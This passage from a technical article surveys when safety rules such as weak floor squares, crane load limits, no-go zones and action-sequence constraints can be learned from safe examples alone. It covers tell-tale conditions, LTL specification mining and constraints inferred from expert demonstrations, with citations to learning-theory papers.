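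A risk score leads to the same difficulty. Suppose each feature adds or subtracts some number of points, and the rule forbids any combination whose total is above a limit. Such a rule can forbid any one combination and nothing else. If each feature that the combination has scores +1 and each feature that it lacks scores −1, only that combination reaches the highest possible total, and the limit can be set just below it. If the class contains all such scores, the only tell-tale for "everything is permitted" is the full list of combinations. Hanneke and colleagues prove that this class fails their test too.

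### Room for one more prohibition

On an endless floor, the permitted set is infinite, so it can't be its own tell-tale. The class of floors with exactly k weak squares is still learnable, because again no candidate is stricter than another. As with a single weak square, the learner can guess the k lowest-numbered squares that no cart has crossed.

If *at most* k squares are weak, the class is unlearnable for the same reason as with at most one. Whatever the log contains, if a candidate has fewer than k weak squares, another uncrossed square could also be weak.

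The same argument applies beyond floors. If a permitted set has infinitely many members that could each be forbidden on its own, with the resulting set still in the class, then it has no tell-tale, because every finite sample omits at least one of those members. Safe examples alone therefore cannot establish that nothing further is forbidden. That has to be learned from another source, such as a building plan that gives the exact number of weak squares.

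If any finite number of squares may be weak, no candidate has a tell-tale, because another square outside any finite set of examples could always be forbidden. Khazraei, Kötzing and Seidel (2020), in *Learning Half-Spaces and other Concept Classes in the Limit with Iterative Learners*, note that this class is learnable from labelled data, even by a learner that sees one item at a time and remembers only its latest guess. The learner can forbid exactly the squares that have had a minus sign so far. Its guess then records every weak square it has seen, and is correct once all of them have appeared.

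Questions about single squares have the same effect in Gold's model, because a learner that asks about every square in turn builds its own informant. They don't help if the learner must be accurate after a fixed number of examples and questions. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, on any infinite set of items, the class of rules that forbid at most one item remains unlearnable under this requirement.

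Learning even the class with exactly one weak square depends on a complete log. Suppose carts only ever use even-numbered squares. If the weak square is odd, the carts will eventually cross every even square. If it is even, they will cross every even square but one. On the squares the carts use, "exactly one is weak" becomes "at most one is weak", which leaves room for one more prohibition. Kleinberg and Wei use this class as an example in a model where the data may omit infinitely many members of the target. Their learner need not find the target, only a set that lies inside it and contains every item that will ever appear in the data. The class is unlearnable even by this weaker standard.

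### Numerical limits

Suppose a crane has a maximum load b, and a program has a log of the loads that operators have lifted safely. The items are the positive rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers), which can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and b is one of them.

If the rule is "at most b tonnes", {b} is a tell-tale, because any other limit that permits a load of b is higher and so less strict. The learner guesses that the limit is the heaviest load in the log, and it is right as soon as someone lifts exactly b tonnes. Every tell-tale for this rule must contain b, because if the heaviest load in a sample is some m less than b, the stricter rule "at most m tonnes" also fits.

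If every candidate rule has the form "strictly less than b tonnes", none of them has a tell-tale. The heaviest load m in any finite sample is below b, so the limit halfway between m and b is stricter and still fits the sample. For example, if the rule is "less than 5" and the heaviest load is 4.9, "less than 4.95" fits too. Nobody can remove the doubt by lifting exactly 5 tonnes, because the rule forbids it.

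This failure is fairly harmless. A program that permits loads up to the heaviest one in the log never settles on a final guess if the limit is strict, but it never permits a forbidden load, and the gap between its guess and the true limit shrinks towards zero. The failure also disappears if the scale only shows multiples of 0.1 tonnes. "Less than 5" then permits the same readings as "at most 4.9", so every rule has a heaviest permitted load.

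Adding the candidate "no limit" makes the class of "at most b" rules unlearnable, as it did for the limits on daily requests. Rounding doesn't help this time, because it still leaves infinitely many possible limits.

### Why the numbers have to be rational

Physical quantities are usually modelled with real numbers, but an interval of real numbers has no text, because a text is a sequence and no sequence can include every real number in an interval. There are also uncountably many possible real limits, and an uncountable class is never learnable. Restricting both the items and the limits to rational numbers avoids both problems. This loses little in practice because every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

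The restriction on the limits matters even if all the items are rational. Suppose we add the single limit √2 to the class of "at most b" rules with rational b. No rational load equals √2, so the heaviest load m in any finite sample is below √2, and "at most m" is a stricter rule that also fits. The rule "at most √2" therefore has no tell-tale. A program can still test whether a load x is permitted by checking whether x² is at most 2, so the class is an indexed family, and computability is not the reason it cannot be learned.

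Another approach is to measure how far a guess is from the target instead of requiring the two to be identical. *Learning Figures with the Hausdorff Metric by Fractals* does this for closed, bounded shapes in Gold's model, using both texts and informants. The Hausdorff distance between two such shapes is the greatest distance from a point of either shape to the nearest point of the other. By this measure, a cautious guess can be useful long before it is exact. If the target is a safe area, however, even a small error matters when the guess includes forbidden points.

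### Boxes, polygons and half-planes

Now let the items be points (x, y) with rational coordinates, and let the permitted set be an area where a mobile robot may drive. All its corners and boundary lines are also rational.

**Closed boxes.** A box contains the points with a ≤ x ≤ b and c ≤ y ≤ d, including the edges. Two opposite corners, (a, c) and (b, d), are a tell-tale, because any box that contains both contains the whole of this box. Two opposite corners are also enough in higher dimensions, even for a box that limits twenty quantities. A tell-tale need not consist of corners, but it must include at least one point on every side. If a sample has no point on the right-hand side, for instance, we can move that side slightly inwards to get a smaller box that still contains the sample.

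**Bounded convex polygons.** A shape is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The corners of a convex polygon are a tell-tale, since any convex shape that contains them contains the polygon. Every corner is needed, because if a sample omits one, we can cut off a small triangle there and leave a smaller convex polygon that still contains the sample. A rectangle therefore needs four points when the class contains all convex polygons, but two are enough when the class contains only boxes.

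There is no upper limit on the number of corners a convex polygon in this class can have, but each polygon has finitely many. Adding a disc makes the class unlearnable because the disc has no tell-tale. Any finite sample from the disc fits inside a convex polygon that is itself inside the disc.

Convexity is also essential. If the class contains all polygons, including those with notches, no candidate has a tell-tale, because any finite sample leaves room on the edge to cut a notch that avoids every sample point. This resembles the case of one more forbidden square, except that the extra prohibition covers a small area.

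A closed half-plane is a straight line and everything on one side of it, such as the region open to a robot that must not cross a barrier. Any single point on the boundary line is a tell-tale for the half-plane. If another closed half-plane lies strictly inside this one, its boundary is parallel and it excludes the larger one's boundary, so it cannot contain that point.

A learner has to take more risk with half-planes than with boxes or polygons. For boxes and polygons, it can guess the smallest candidate that contains the data, which always lies inside the target. But a finite set of points has no smallest half-plane around it. Many lines can touch the data and leave all of it on one side, and a half-plane whose boundary is slightly tilted from the true one permits some forbidden points far from the data. The learner eventually rules out each wrong tilt, but it may guess several of them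 first. A cautious robot could stay inside the smallest convex polygon around its data, since every half-plane that fits the data permits that area. This would be safe, but the robot would never settle on a final region.

Hanneke and colleagues found that questions make a large difference here. Earlier work had shown that half-planes are not learnable in their sense from positive examples alone, which matches this difficulty. With questions, they are. The method starts with the smallest convex polygon around the examples:

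1. Choose a corner of the polygon and extend the two edges that meet there, to form a wedge.
2. Close the wedge with a third line, so that the resulting triangle contains the whole polygon.
3. Ask whether the three corners of the triangle are permitted. If all three are, return the triangle. Otherwise, try another corner of the polygon.

If all three answers are yes, the whole triangle is permitted, because a half-plane is convex. Some corner of the polygon always works. It is the first corner touched by a line that slides towards the polygon while staying parallel to the unknown boundary. The wedge at that corner lies entirely on the permitted side, and another line can close it into a triangle that also lies on that side. This triangle is safe and covers most future examples, because triangles are such a simple class that one drawn around enough random examples rarely misses much.

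The paper extends the method to any number of dimensions, with the number of questions growing roughly as the cube of the dimension. But the questions may concern forbidden points, so a "no" is a negative example. A supervisor or a simulator could answer them, but a robot that drove to the point to find out might cross the barrier.

Convex polygons and half-planes are each learnable classes, but their union is not. Any finite sample from a half-plane fits inside a large triangle within that half-plane. The triangle is a stricter rule, so the half-plane has no tell-tale. The robot therefore can't distinguish a single barrier from one side of a fenced yard whose other sides lie beyond everything it has seen. Restricting the polygons to triangles doesn't help. If the robot can't leave a site with a known boundary, however, each half-plane becomes an ordinary polygon within the site, and the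 combined class is learnable.

### No-go zones

When a rule keeps a robot out of one area, the permitted set surrounds that area. Suppose the rule forbids exactly one rectangular zone on an infinite grid of cells, and the zone is finite and covers at least one cell. A stricter rule then forbids a larger zone that contains the true one.

Let the true zone cover columns 3 to 5 and rows 2 to 4. The four cells directly beside it, (2, 3), (6, 3), (4, 1) and (4, 5), written as (column, row), form a tell-tale, with one cell on each side. A larger rectangle that contains the zone must extend past at least one side. If it extends to the right, it includes column 6 and still covers row 3, so it contains the permitted cell (6, 3). The same argument works for the other three sides.

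A tell-tale must include at least one cell directly beside the zone on each side. If the sample has no cell from column 6 beside the zone, for example, a zone that covers columns 3 to 6 also fits.

As with a single weak square, a log that covers only a small part of the grid is consistent with many possible no-go zones elsewhere, so a robot that acts on an early guess may drive into the real zone.

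If *at most* one zone is forbidden, the class also contains "no zone", which has no tell-tale on an endless grid, because a one-cell zone could lie outside any finite set of cells the robot has seen someone use. Requiring every zone to be large doesn't help, because there is always room for a large zone beyond the data. On a finite floor, a minimum zone size makes the tell-tale much smaller. If the floor has 100 by 100 cells and every zone covers at least 3 by 3, the 1,089 cells whose row and column numbers are both multiples of 3 are a tell-tale for "no zone". If one-cell zones were allowed, the tell-tale would have to include all 10,000 cells.

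A class of rules with exactly two rectangular zones is unlearnable if the zones may overlap. One zone may then lie inside the other, leaving a single visible rectangle. A stricter rule could keep this rectangle as one zone and put the second anywhere the robot has no data, so "exactly two" amounts to "one or two". The class is learnable if no cell of one zone may share an edge with a cell of the other. A tell-tale then consists of one cell beside each side of each zone, because any larger pair of zones must extend past some side of a true zone and would cover one of these cells.

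The table collects the main verdicts. All of them concern unrestricted learners.

| Class of rules | Learnable from safe examples? | Tell-tale, or the rule that lacks one |
|---|---|---|
| Any class over finitely many states | Yes | At worst, the whole permitted set |
| Exactly k forbidden squares, endless floor | Yes | The empty set |
| At most k forbidden squares (k ≥ 1), endless floor | No | Any rule with fewer than k prohibitions |
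| x at most b | Yes | {b} |
| x strictly below b | No | Every rule in the class |
| x at most b, or no limit | No | "No limit" |
| Closed boxes | Yes | Two opposite corners |
| Bounded convex polygons | Yes | All corners |
| Closed half-planes | Yes | One point on the boundary |
| Convex polygons and half-planes together | No | Every half-plane |
| Exactly one rectangular no-go zone, endless grid | Yes | Four cells, one beside each side |
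| At most one rectangular no-go zone, endless grid | No | "No zone" |

If a learnable class has rational limits or whole cells, a program can compute each rule's tell-tale from the rule's description, so it can learn the class conservatively.

### Someone has to go to the edge

Most of these tell-tales lie on the boundary of the permitted set, so the learner has to see someone lift exactly the maximum load, drive along every side of the box or pass directly beside the no-go zone. This eventually happens in the model because a text must include every permitted item, but real examples may lack these cases because careful people tend to avoid the boundary.

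If people always keep the same margin from a limit, their log may be a complete text for a stricter rule. If the limit is 5 tonnes but operators lift every load up to 4.5 tonnes and nothing heavier, the learner settles on 4.5. Likewise, if drivers use every cell except a forbidden zone of 3 by 3 cells and the ring of cells around it, the learner settles on a zone of 5 by 5. Both errors are on the safe side, but more data of the same kind cannot distinguish the rule from the habit, and a robot that learned this way might avoid a narrow passage that is permitted.

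One could ask people to approach the boundary on purpose, but the examples that would teach the robot most are also the ones where a small slip causes an accident. One such visit is enough for a tell-tale for a half-plane, while a convex polygon requires a visit to every corner.

### Learning with finitely many errors

Because exact learning fails so often, one could instead accept a final guess that is wrong about only finitely many items. *Inductive inference of approximations for recursive concepts* (Lange, Grieser and Zeugmann, 2005) studies this standard for indexed families. The looser standard changes which classes are learnable, but it is useless for many safety rules.

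The first example is the class of rules that forbid at most one item. No learner can learn this class exactly from text. If the final guess may contain one error, a learner can succeed by answering that everything is permitted, and it can give this as its final answer before seeing any data. In the warehouse example, a robot that treats the only weak square as safe would count as a success.

The same learner succeeds whenever the forbidden set is finite and the standard allows any finite number of errors. It "learns" the class with at most k weak squares, and the class with at most one no-go zone, by ignoring the constraint. The standard does not distinguish errors that permit something forbidden from errors that forbid something permitted, and it tolerates finitely many of either, even though a finite forbidden set can contain everything that matters for safety.

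Lange, Grieser and Zeugmann also cite a version of the tell-tale condition for this standard. It allows a smaller candidate to contain the tell-tale as long as it differs from the larger one in only finitely many items. (For a program, one procedure must again be able to list the tell-tales.) The new standard doesn't help with strict limits, because "less than 4.95" forbids infinitely many rational loads that "less than 5" permits. For the same reason, it doesn't help with "no limit" or with the union of polygons and half-planes. It does remove the failure for the classes with finite forbidden sets, where the allowed errors can cover the whole constraint.

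Allowing finitely many errors also weakens other safeguards. A program can then learn conservatively whatever it can learn at all, which is not true of exact learning. The proof uses a learner that leaves the first example it saw out of every guess. Each guess therefore contradicts the data, so a conservative learner may change it at any time.

A better standard for safety would allow only errors of omission. In *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) study such a standard for programs that generate text. From some step on, the learner's output must lie inside the target, but it may omit finitely many members. They prove that a learner can meet this standard for a countable class exactly when every candidate L has a finite subset T such that any candidate that contains T and lies inside L omits only finitely many members of L. The class with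 at most one forbidden item meets this condition because its candidates differ in at most two items.

The same is true if any finite number of squares may be weak, and a simple learner works. After n log entries, it forbids every square numbered up to n that no cart has crossed and permits all the others. Once n reaches the number of the highest weak square, the learner forbids every weak square, along with at most finitely many sound ones. Before that, it permits any weak squares numbered above n, and it can't determine from the log when it has stopped doing so.

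This learner also keeps changing its output, because carts continue to cross squares it has forbidden. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that some such instability is unavoidable. If the output must eventually stop changing, one-sided tolerance makes no additional class learnable, and every candidate needs a full tell-tale again. So a robot on the endless floor can become safe while forbidding only finitely many sound squares, but only if it can revise its map indefinitely.

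## Rules about sequences of actions

Some safety rules concern the order of actions. For example, a delivery robot with the rule "never move while the door is open" may open its door, but must close it before moving. We can treat such a rule as a permitted set in which each item is a whole sequence of actions. If the robot's door starts closed, the set includes "move, open, close, move" but not "open, move".

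This set is *prefix-closed*, meaning that if it contains a sequence, it also contains every beginning of that sequence. A robot that has kept the rule for ten actions also kept it for the first nine, and no later action can undo a violation. Demands such as "close the door eventually" are not prefix-closed, because a robot may first meet them on its tenth action.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, already write rules in this form. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, describes a wheeled robot that is likely to malfunction after two right turns in a row, so the rule forbids this. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prohibit programs that play video games from dithering (left, right, left, right) or moving in the same direction four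 times in a row. A finite automaton, the kind of machine that recognizes regular sets, tracks the actions and enters a special state when an action breaks the rule. The program can test each action on the automaton before taking it, and choose a different one if that action would break the rule.

Quint and colleagues wrote these rules by hand. A learner would have to find them from a log of permitted sequences.

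### A chain of regular rules

No learner can learn, from positive examples alone, every prefix-closed rule that a finite automaton can check. Let a stand for lifting an arm and b for waiting, and consider the rules "at most n a's" for n = 0, 1, 2, … An automaton needs only n + 2 states to check such a rule, one for each count from 0 to n and one for a violation. Each rule permits more than the one before, and together they permit every sequence. The rule "any number of a's" has no tell-tale because it is the union of this endless chain of stricter rules.

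Leaving out rules that eventually force the robot to stop doesn't make the class learnable from positive examples, because every rule in this chain always allows waiting.

### Forbidden blocks of a known length

A rule is *strictly k-local* if it forbids certain blocks of k consecutive actions and permits every sequence that contains none of them. Chen's rule is strictly 2-local, and the rules against dithering and repeated moves are strictly 4-local. With m possible actions, there are mᵏ blocks, each forbidden or not, so there are only finitely many rules for a given k. Every rule therefore has a tell-tale if k is known.

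The door rule is strictly 2-local if open, close and move are the only actions. In any sequence that breaks the rule, the first move made while the door is open comes directly after "open", since closing the door would make the move safe. The rule therefore forbids only one of the nine possible pairs of consecutive actions, "open" followed by "move".

A simple learner forbids every pair that it has not yet seen in the log.

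| Step | New sequence | Pairs seen for the first time | Pairs still forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | move, open, close | move–open, open–close | 7 |
| 2 | close, move, move | close–move, move–move | 5 |
| 3 | open, close, close, open | close–close, close–open | 3 |
| 4 | move, close, open, open | move–close, open–open | only open–move |

The fourth guess is correct and never changes. The earlier guesses are too strict but safe, because every pair they permit has occurred in a permitted sequence. Unlike the learner that memorizes finite sets, this learner generalizes. After step 2 it permits any number of moves in a row, though it has seen only two.

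A finite sample is a tell-tale for the door rule exactly when its sequences together contain all eight permitted pairs. If a pair is missing, the stricter rule that also forbids it fits the sample. A single sequence can be enough, since "move, move, close, close, move, open, close, open, open" contains all eight.

Some of these pairs might never occur in a real log. People have little reason to open a door that is already open, so the learner may forbid open–open forever, which does little harm. Longer blocks cause more trouble, because with ten actions and k = 4 there are 10,000 blocks, and the learner forbids each permitted one until someone performs it.

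### Why the length has to be known

If k can be any number, the class is unlearnable, because the rule "everything is permitted" has no tell-tale. For any finite sample, let w be a sequence one action longer than the longest example. The rule that forbids only the block w is stricter than "everything is permitted", but it still permits the whole sample, because no example is long enough to contain w.

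If one rule may forbid blocks of several lengths, no rule that permits arbitrarily long sequences has a tell-tale, because another prohibition can always be added, as on the endless floor. For example, if a robot's log contains no run of forty actions, it is consistent both with a rule against some rare forty-action routine and with no rule at all.

A known upper limit on the length of forbidden sequences makes the class finite again, but a high limit requires more data. If rules may forbid triples as well as pairs, a tell-tale for the door rule must contain all 21 permitted triples.

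### Automata with a limited number of states

If the robot has a fourth action, wait, the door rule is no longer strictly k-local for any k. The sequence "open", then k − 1 waits, then "move" is forbidden, but it contains only two blocks of length k. These are "open" followed by k − 1 waits, and k − 1 waits followed by "move", and both are permitted sequences in their own right. A rule based only on blocks of length k must therefore permit the whole sequence.

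An automaton avoids this difficulty because it only has to track whether the door is open. Two working states and a violation state are enough, however long the robot waits. We can write any such rule as a table with a row for each working state and a column for each of the four actions. Each of the eight entries is one of the three states, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible tables. The class is therefore finite, which makes it learnable. But with five working states there are 6²⁰ tables, more than three quadrillion, although many of them describe the same rule.

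For automata with at most n states, a program can even compute the tell-tales. A lemma in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) implies that the permitted sequences with at most n² actions form a tell-tale set. If a stricter rule forbids a sequence that the target permits, we can run both automata side by side on the shortest such sequence. There are at most n² pairs of states. If a pair occurred twice, we could cut out the actions in between and get a shorter sequence with the same result. So the shortest sequence has at most n² actions and belongs to the tell-tale set, which means the stricter rule doesn't fit that set. Since a program can list the whole set and stop, it can learn the class conservatively.

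As with k, the learner has to know the limit on the number of states. Without that limit, the class contains the whole chain of rules "at most n a's", whose automata need more states as n grows.

### Mining rules from logs of good behaviour

Engineers who want to verify a system often lack a precise statement of what it should do, and *specification mining* programs try to extract one from recorded behaviour. Many of these programs write their results in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. They usually look for the shortest formula that fits the records. Neider and Roy (2025) point out in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* that with positive examples alone, the shortest formula is "true", which permits everything. Only two of the twelve entries in their table of methods work from positive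 examples alone.

*Learning Properties in LTL ∩ ACTL from Positive Examples Only* (Ehlers, Gavran and Neider, 2020) gave an early answer, a learning algorithm restricted to part of LTL. According to Roy and colleagues, the method does not extend to all of LTL because it depends on a special kind of automaton that cannot express all of it.

Roy and colleagues keep the full logic, interpreted over finite sequences, and combine a size limit with a preference for strictness, as Avellaneda and Petrenko had earlier done for automata. The user sets the maximum size of the formula. Among the formulas within that limit that fit all the examples, the program looks for one that is as strict as possible, meaning that no other permits a proper subset of the sequences it permits. The limit is needed because the strictest formula of any size would permit only the examples. Without the preference for strictness,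 "true" would be an acceptable answer, although it permits every sequence.

Given a full text, these preferences are enough to learn any rule that has a formula within the size limit. Only finitely many formulas are that small, so the text eventually eliminates every one that forbids something the target permits. The target is the strictest of those that remain. Several formulas may express it, so the program needs a fixed way to choose among them. The size limit plays the same role as the known n did for automata, and a user who sets it too low excludes the right answer.

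The experiments were less reassuring. Roy and colleagues took 12 common LTL patterns, generated 10,000 positive sequences of ten steps from each, and ran two programs on them with a size limit of 10. The better program found a formula at least as strict as the true one for five of the 12 patterns, and the other did so for three. In the remaining cases, the learned formula made the dangerous error of permitting some sequence that the true one forbids.

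This is consistent with the argument above. The programs had 1,000 seconds for each pattern. The better one compared formulas only on sequences of up to eight steps, because the length needed to guarantee a correct comparison grows doubly exponentially with formula size. Two of the true formulas, as the paper writes them, also exceed the size limit. But a user who wants a safety rule would face the same obstacles.

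Another experiment used 10,000 records from a simulated drone. The programs found that the drone either always glides or never does, and that a change of yaw always comes with a change of roll. These are good descriptions of how the drone flew, which is what Roy and colleagues wanted. They would be dubious safety rules, because we can't tell from the log whether yawing without rolling is dangerous or just something this drone never did.

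More recent work often uses labelled examples again. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, handle faulty sensors by grouping each recorded sequence with all those that differ from it in a few places. The formula must fit at least one sequence from each group, apart from a tolerated share of misfits. The method still uses both positive and negative records. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026) examines when a finite set of labelled examples fits just one formula in a class. This condition is stricter than the one for a tell-tale, which may also fit larger candidates.

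In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) describe a program that chooses its own questions. It keeps a list of candidate formulas, constructs sequences that some candidates accept and others reject, and asks a teacher to label those sequences. In tests with a simulated teacher and 36 target formulas, the program identified every target when it compared all the remaining candidates. It needed fewer than seven questions on average, beyond an initial ten sequences. Here too, identification is guaranteed only for a bounded class of formulas. For a safety rule, the teacher would have to recognize a forbidden sequence on paper, but no robot would have to carry it out.

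### Examples that show which actions were allowed

A log can contain negative information even if it records no violations of the rule. Suppose the robot's operator uses a control panel that greys out forbidden buttons, and the log records the panel before every action. The record of "open, close" then also shows that the move button was grey after "open".

*Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026) studies examples that are members of the target, with two labels for each prefix. One label shows whether the prefix is itself in the target, and the other lists the next symbols that can still lead to a member.

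Their example of why ordinary positive data fail compares the set of strings that contain only 1s with the set of all strings of 0s and 1s. Every string of 1s and all its beginnings belong to both sets, so the first kind of label doesn't help. The second kind distinguishes the sets immediately, because 0 is missing from the list of possible next symbols when the set contains only strings of 1s.

Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that if two automata recognize different sets and the target is not empty, their labels differ on some member of the target. That member eventually appears in any text. Identification by enumeration, which failed on plain text, therefore learns the class of all regular sets from text with these labels, without knowing the number of states in advance. If the number is known, a finite set of labelled examples is enough to single out the target.

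For prefix-closed rules, the labels turn a text into an informant. Every forbidden sequence has a first action that breaks the rule. The actions before it form a permitted sequence, which must appear in the text, and its labels show that the next action was not allowed. So a program can learn every indexed family of prefix-closed rules from such a log, including all those in this section that could not be learned without the labels.

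Learning may still take too long. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time method can learn all automata from these labels, even approximately. They take an automaton for strings of N bits that is hard to learn from ordinary labelled examples, and build an only slightly larger one for strings of N + 1 bits. The new automaton accepts every string that ends in 1, and accepts a string that ends in 0 only when the original accepts its first N bits. Before the last bit, both 0 and 1 are always possible, so those labels carry no information. The only informative label is whether 0 may come last, which is the original yes-or-no label for the first N bits.

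A learner that can also ask questions avoids this obstacle. The paper extends Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which asks whether chosen strings belong to the target. The teacher is a language model, which produces text one symbol at a time. If the model's sampling rule discards improbable symbols, those that remain are the allowed next symbols, and the algorithm tries to recover the set of all strings the model can produce.

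The experiments used small models trained on 11 regular sets. For balanced brackets nested to a limited depth, about 10 to 100 examples with next-symbol labels were enough to recover the automaton, while a version with only yes-or-no labels failed with 1,000 examples. Another model, which had learned to produce strings with an odd number of 1s, made no mistakes in 1,000 samples, but the automaton extracted from it revealed about 1,000 wrong strings it could produce. The method doesn't yet scale to large language models, because their vocabularies are too big and their possible outputs may not form a regular set.

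### Letting a program check for tell-tales

So far each class has needed its own argument, but for some classes a program can decide whether the tell-tale condition holds. Jain, Luo and Stephan (2009) proved this for *automatic* classes in *Learnability of Automatic Classes*. In an automatic class, every set has a name, written as a string of letters, and the names form a regular set. One finite automaton checks membership for all the sets by reading a set's name and an item side by side, one letter of each at a time.

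A rule might forbid a machine to start its day with one particular sequence of actions, such as "power on, skip test, move". The class contains one such rule for every possible sequence, and each rule is named by the sequence it forbids. An automaton can compare the name with the machine's actions step by step and reject if the actions begin with the whole name, so the class is automatic. Every rule in it is also prefix-closed.

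The decision method relies on an older theorem about relations that automata can check in this way. A program can decide any statement about them that uses only "and", "or", "not", "for every string" and "there is a string". The tell-tale condition isn't yet of this form, since it speaks of finite *sets* of strings. Jain and colleagues therefore list all strings by length, and alphabetically within each length, and replace the finite set by a cut-off. A string x is a cut-off for L if the members of L up to x form a tell-tale. If L has any tell-tale, its last member is a cut-off, because adding more members of L to a tell-tale leaves it a tell-tale. The condition now reads:

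For every name i there is a string x such that no set in the class both contains all members of Lᵢ up to x and is a proper subset of Lᵢ.

This speaks only of strings, so a program can decide it from the automaton that defines the class.

The class of rules that each forbid one start-up sequence can be learned from positive examples alone. A stricter rule in the class forbids a shorter beginning of the same sequence, such as "power on" alone. The original rule permits the sequence "power on, skip test", but every stricter rule forbids it, so that sequence is a tell-tale by itself. If we add the rule "everything is permitted", the class can no longer be learned this way, because the forbidden start-up sequence could always be longer than any sequence in the log.

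For automatic classes, the halting problem never prevents a program from finding tell-tales that exist. Jain and colleagues show that if every set in such a class has a tell-tale, a program can learn the class, and can do so conservatively and without regard to the order or repetition of the examples.

The method does not cover every class of regular rules. *On Automatic Families* (Jain, Ong and colleagues, 2010) showed that each set in an automatic class has a name no longer than the number of states of its smallest automaton, plus a constant. The number of sets with n states therefore grows at most exponentially with n, but the number of prefix-closed rules grows faster. With two actions and n working states, we can let the first action lead from each state to the next, and forbid it in the last. The second action can then lead from each state to any of the n states, which gives nⁿ different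 rules. The class of all regular prefix-closed rules is therefore not automatic.

Jain, Luo and Stephan also considered learners that must be finite automata, which compute their next guess and memory from the previous ones and the newest example. Suppose that all binary codes of some length are valid except one. An ordinary program can learn this class of rules, but such an automaton cannot. After it has seen m codes of length m, its guess and memory have a combined length of at most about a constant times m. There are far more possible sets of m codes than strings of that length, so two different sets must leave the learner with the same guess and memory. Let y be a code that is only in the first set, and z a code that is only in the second. If the text then continues with all the codes except y and z, the learner makes the same guesses in both cases, although the invalid code is z in the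 first case and y in the second.

With negative examples, neither this limit nor the tell-tale condition applies. Jain, Kinber and Stephan found in *Automatic Learning from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples* that automata that also receive counterexamples can learn every automatic class, using memory bounded by the length of the longest example so far.

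## Constraints inferred from expert demonstrations

Counterexamples have to come from a teacher who already knows the rule. A robot that learns from recorded demonstrations usually has only the recordings, which are less complete than a text because experts never show everything the rule permits. But experts choose their actions for a reason, and a learner that knows the reason can sometimes work out what the rule forbids.

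### Logs that leave things out

Kleinberg and Wei study incomplete data in a model they call *partial enumeration*. An adversary picks a target K from the class and an infinite subset C of K. It then shows the learner every item of C, in any order, and nothing else.

No learner can be expected to find K from such data, because two candidates that both contain C can produce exactly the same log. The goal is therefore weaker. From some step on, the learner's guess M must satisfy

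C ⊆ M ⊆ K.

In the warehouse, this means that the robot eventually permits every square the carts will ever use, and no weak square. If C happens to be the whole of K, then M must equal K, and the goal is the same as before. (If C could be finite, a learner could succeed by memorizing the log, so the model requires infinite sets.)

A learner can guess a set that is not one of the candidates. Suppose each candidate is the set of multiples of a different prime, and the data are the multiples of 6. The target may be the multiples of 2 or the multiples of 3, so choosing either one risks permitting too much. Their intersection, the multiples of 6, lies inside both, so guessing it permits nothing that the target forbids.

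Even this weaker goal cannot be achieved for the endless floor with exactly one weak square, as the earlier example of carts that use only even-numbered squares showed. An adversary can hold back one even square until the learner forbids it, as the learner must in case that square is the weak one. The adversary then shows that square, holds back a higher one, and repeats, so infinitely often the learner's guess forbids a square that carts use.

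By Kleinberg and Wei's theorem, a learner can reach the weaker goal exactly when every infinite set C that lies inside some candidate has a finite subset F such that any candidate containing F either contains all of C or shares only finitely many items with it. They state this as the T_D condition, applied to the candidates' overlaps with each C. F works like a tell-tale for the data instead of for the target. If some C has no such F, the adversary can always present the data as coming from a candidate that lacks part of C, wait until the guess fits inside that candidate, and then show an item of C that the candidate lacks.

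Any finite class meets this condition. So does the class of multiples of k, because a learner can guess the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the data. If the target is the multiples of 6 but the log contains only multiples of 12, the learner guesses the multiples of 12, which is safe and covers the log. Kleinberg and Wei extend this to all sequences with equal gaps, such as 5, 8, 11, for which the learner needs only the smallest number in the data and the greatest common divisor of the differences.

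The crane's rules of the form "at most b tonnes" are learnable from a full text but fail this condition. Suppose the limit is 5 tonnes, and operators eventually lift every load below 4.5 tonnes but none of 4.5 tonnes or more. If the heaviest load in a finite log is m, the rule "at most m" fits the log and shares infinitely many loads with C, but it does not contain all of C. As with strict limits, the failure is fairly harmless, because a program can permit loads up to the heaviest one in the log.

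An inspector's certificate made the floor with at most one weak square learnable, but it doesn't help here because an incomplete log may omit it. Kleinberg and Wei prove more generally that removing finitely many items from every candidate never changes whether a class meets the weaker goal.

A learner that only has to avoid permitting anything forbidden can succeed on every countable class. Kleinberg and Wei describe a learner whose guess, from some step on, is always an infinite subset of K. It intersects the candidates that fit the data, in order, for as long as the result remains infinite. If the result never becomes finite, the learner stops after n candidates at step n.

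Only finitely many candidates come before K on the list. Those that lack some item of C eventually drop out, and the rest contain C. Their intersection with K therefore also contains C, so it is infinite, and the learner includes K in the intersection. From then on, the guess permits nothing outside K.

On the floor with one weak square, at step n this learner forbids the n lowest-numbered squares that no cart has crossed so far. It eventually forbids the weak square permanently, even if carts use only a small part of the floor.

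### A detour as a negative example

Demonstrations can also contain more information than a text. Suppose a warehouse worker takes the quickest permitted route on every trip. The floor is a grid with seven columns and three rows, and each move goes to a cell directly beside, above or below the current one. The worker has to get from the left end of the middle row to the right end. The direct route takes 6 moves, but the worker takes 8:

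| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 3** | ? | ? | route | route | route | ? | ? |
| **Row 2** | start | route | route | forbidden | route | route | goal |
| **Row 1** | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

A learner that knows the worker's aim can draw these conclusions:

- The nine cells on the worker's route are permitted.
- Some cell on the direct route is forbidden, or the worker would have taken it. Six of its seven cells are on the worker's route too, so the forbidden one is the cell in column 4.
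- The other 11 cells may be permitted or forbidden. Every route through any of them takes at least 8 moves, so the worker had no reason to prefer one.

A text would show only the nine permitted cells, and "every cell is permitted" would still fit. The detour rules that out.

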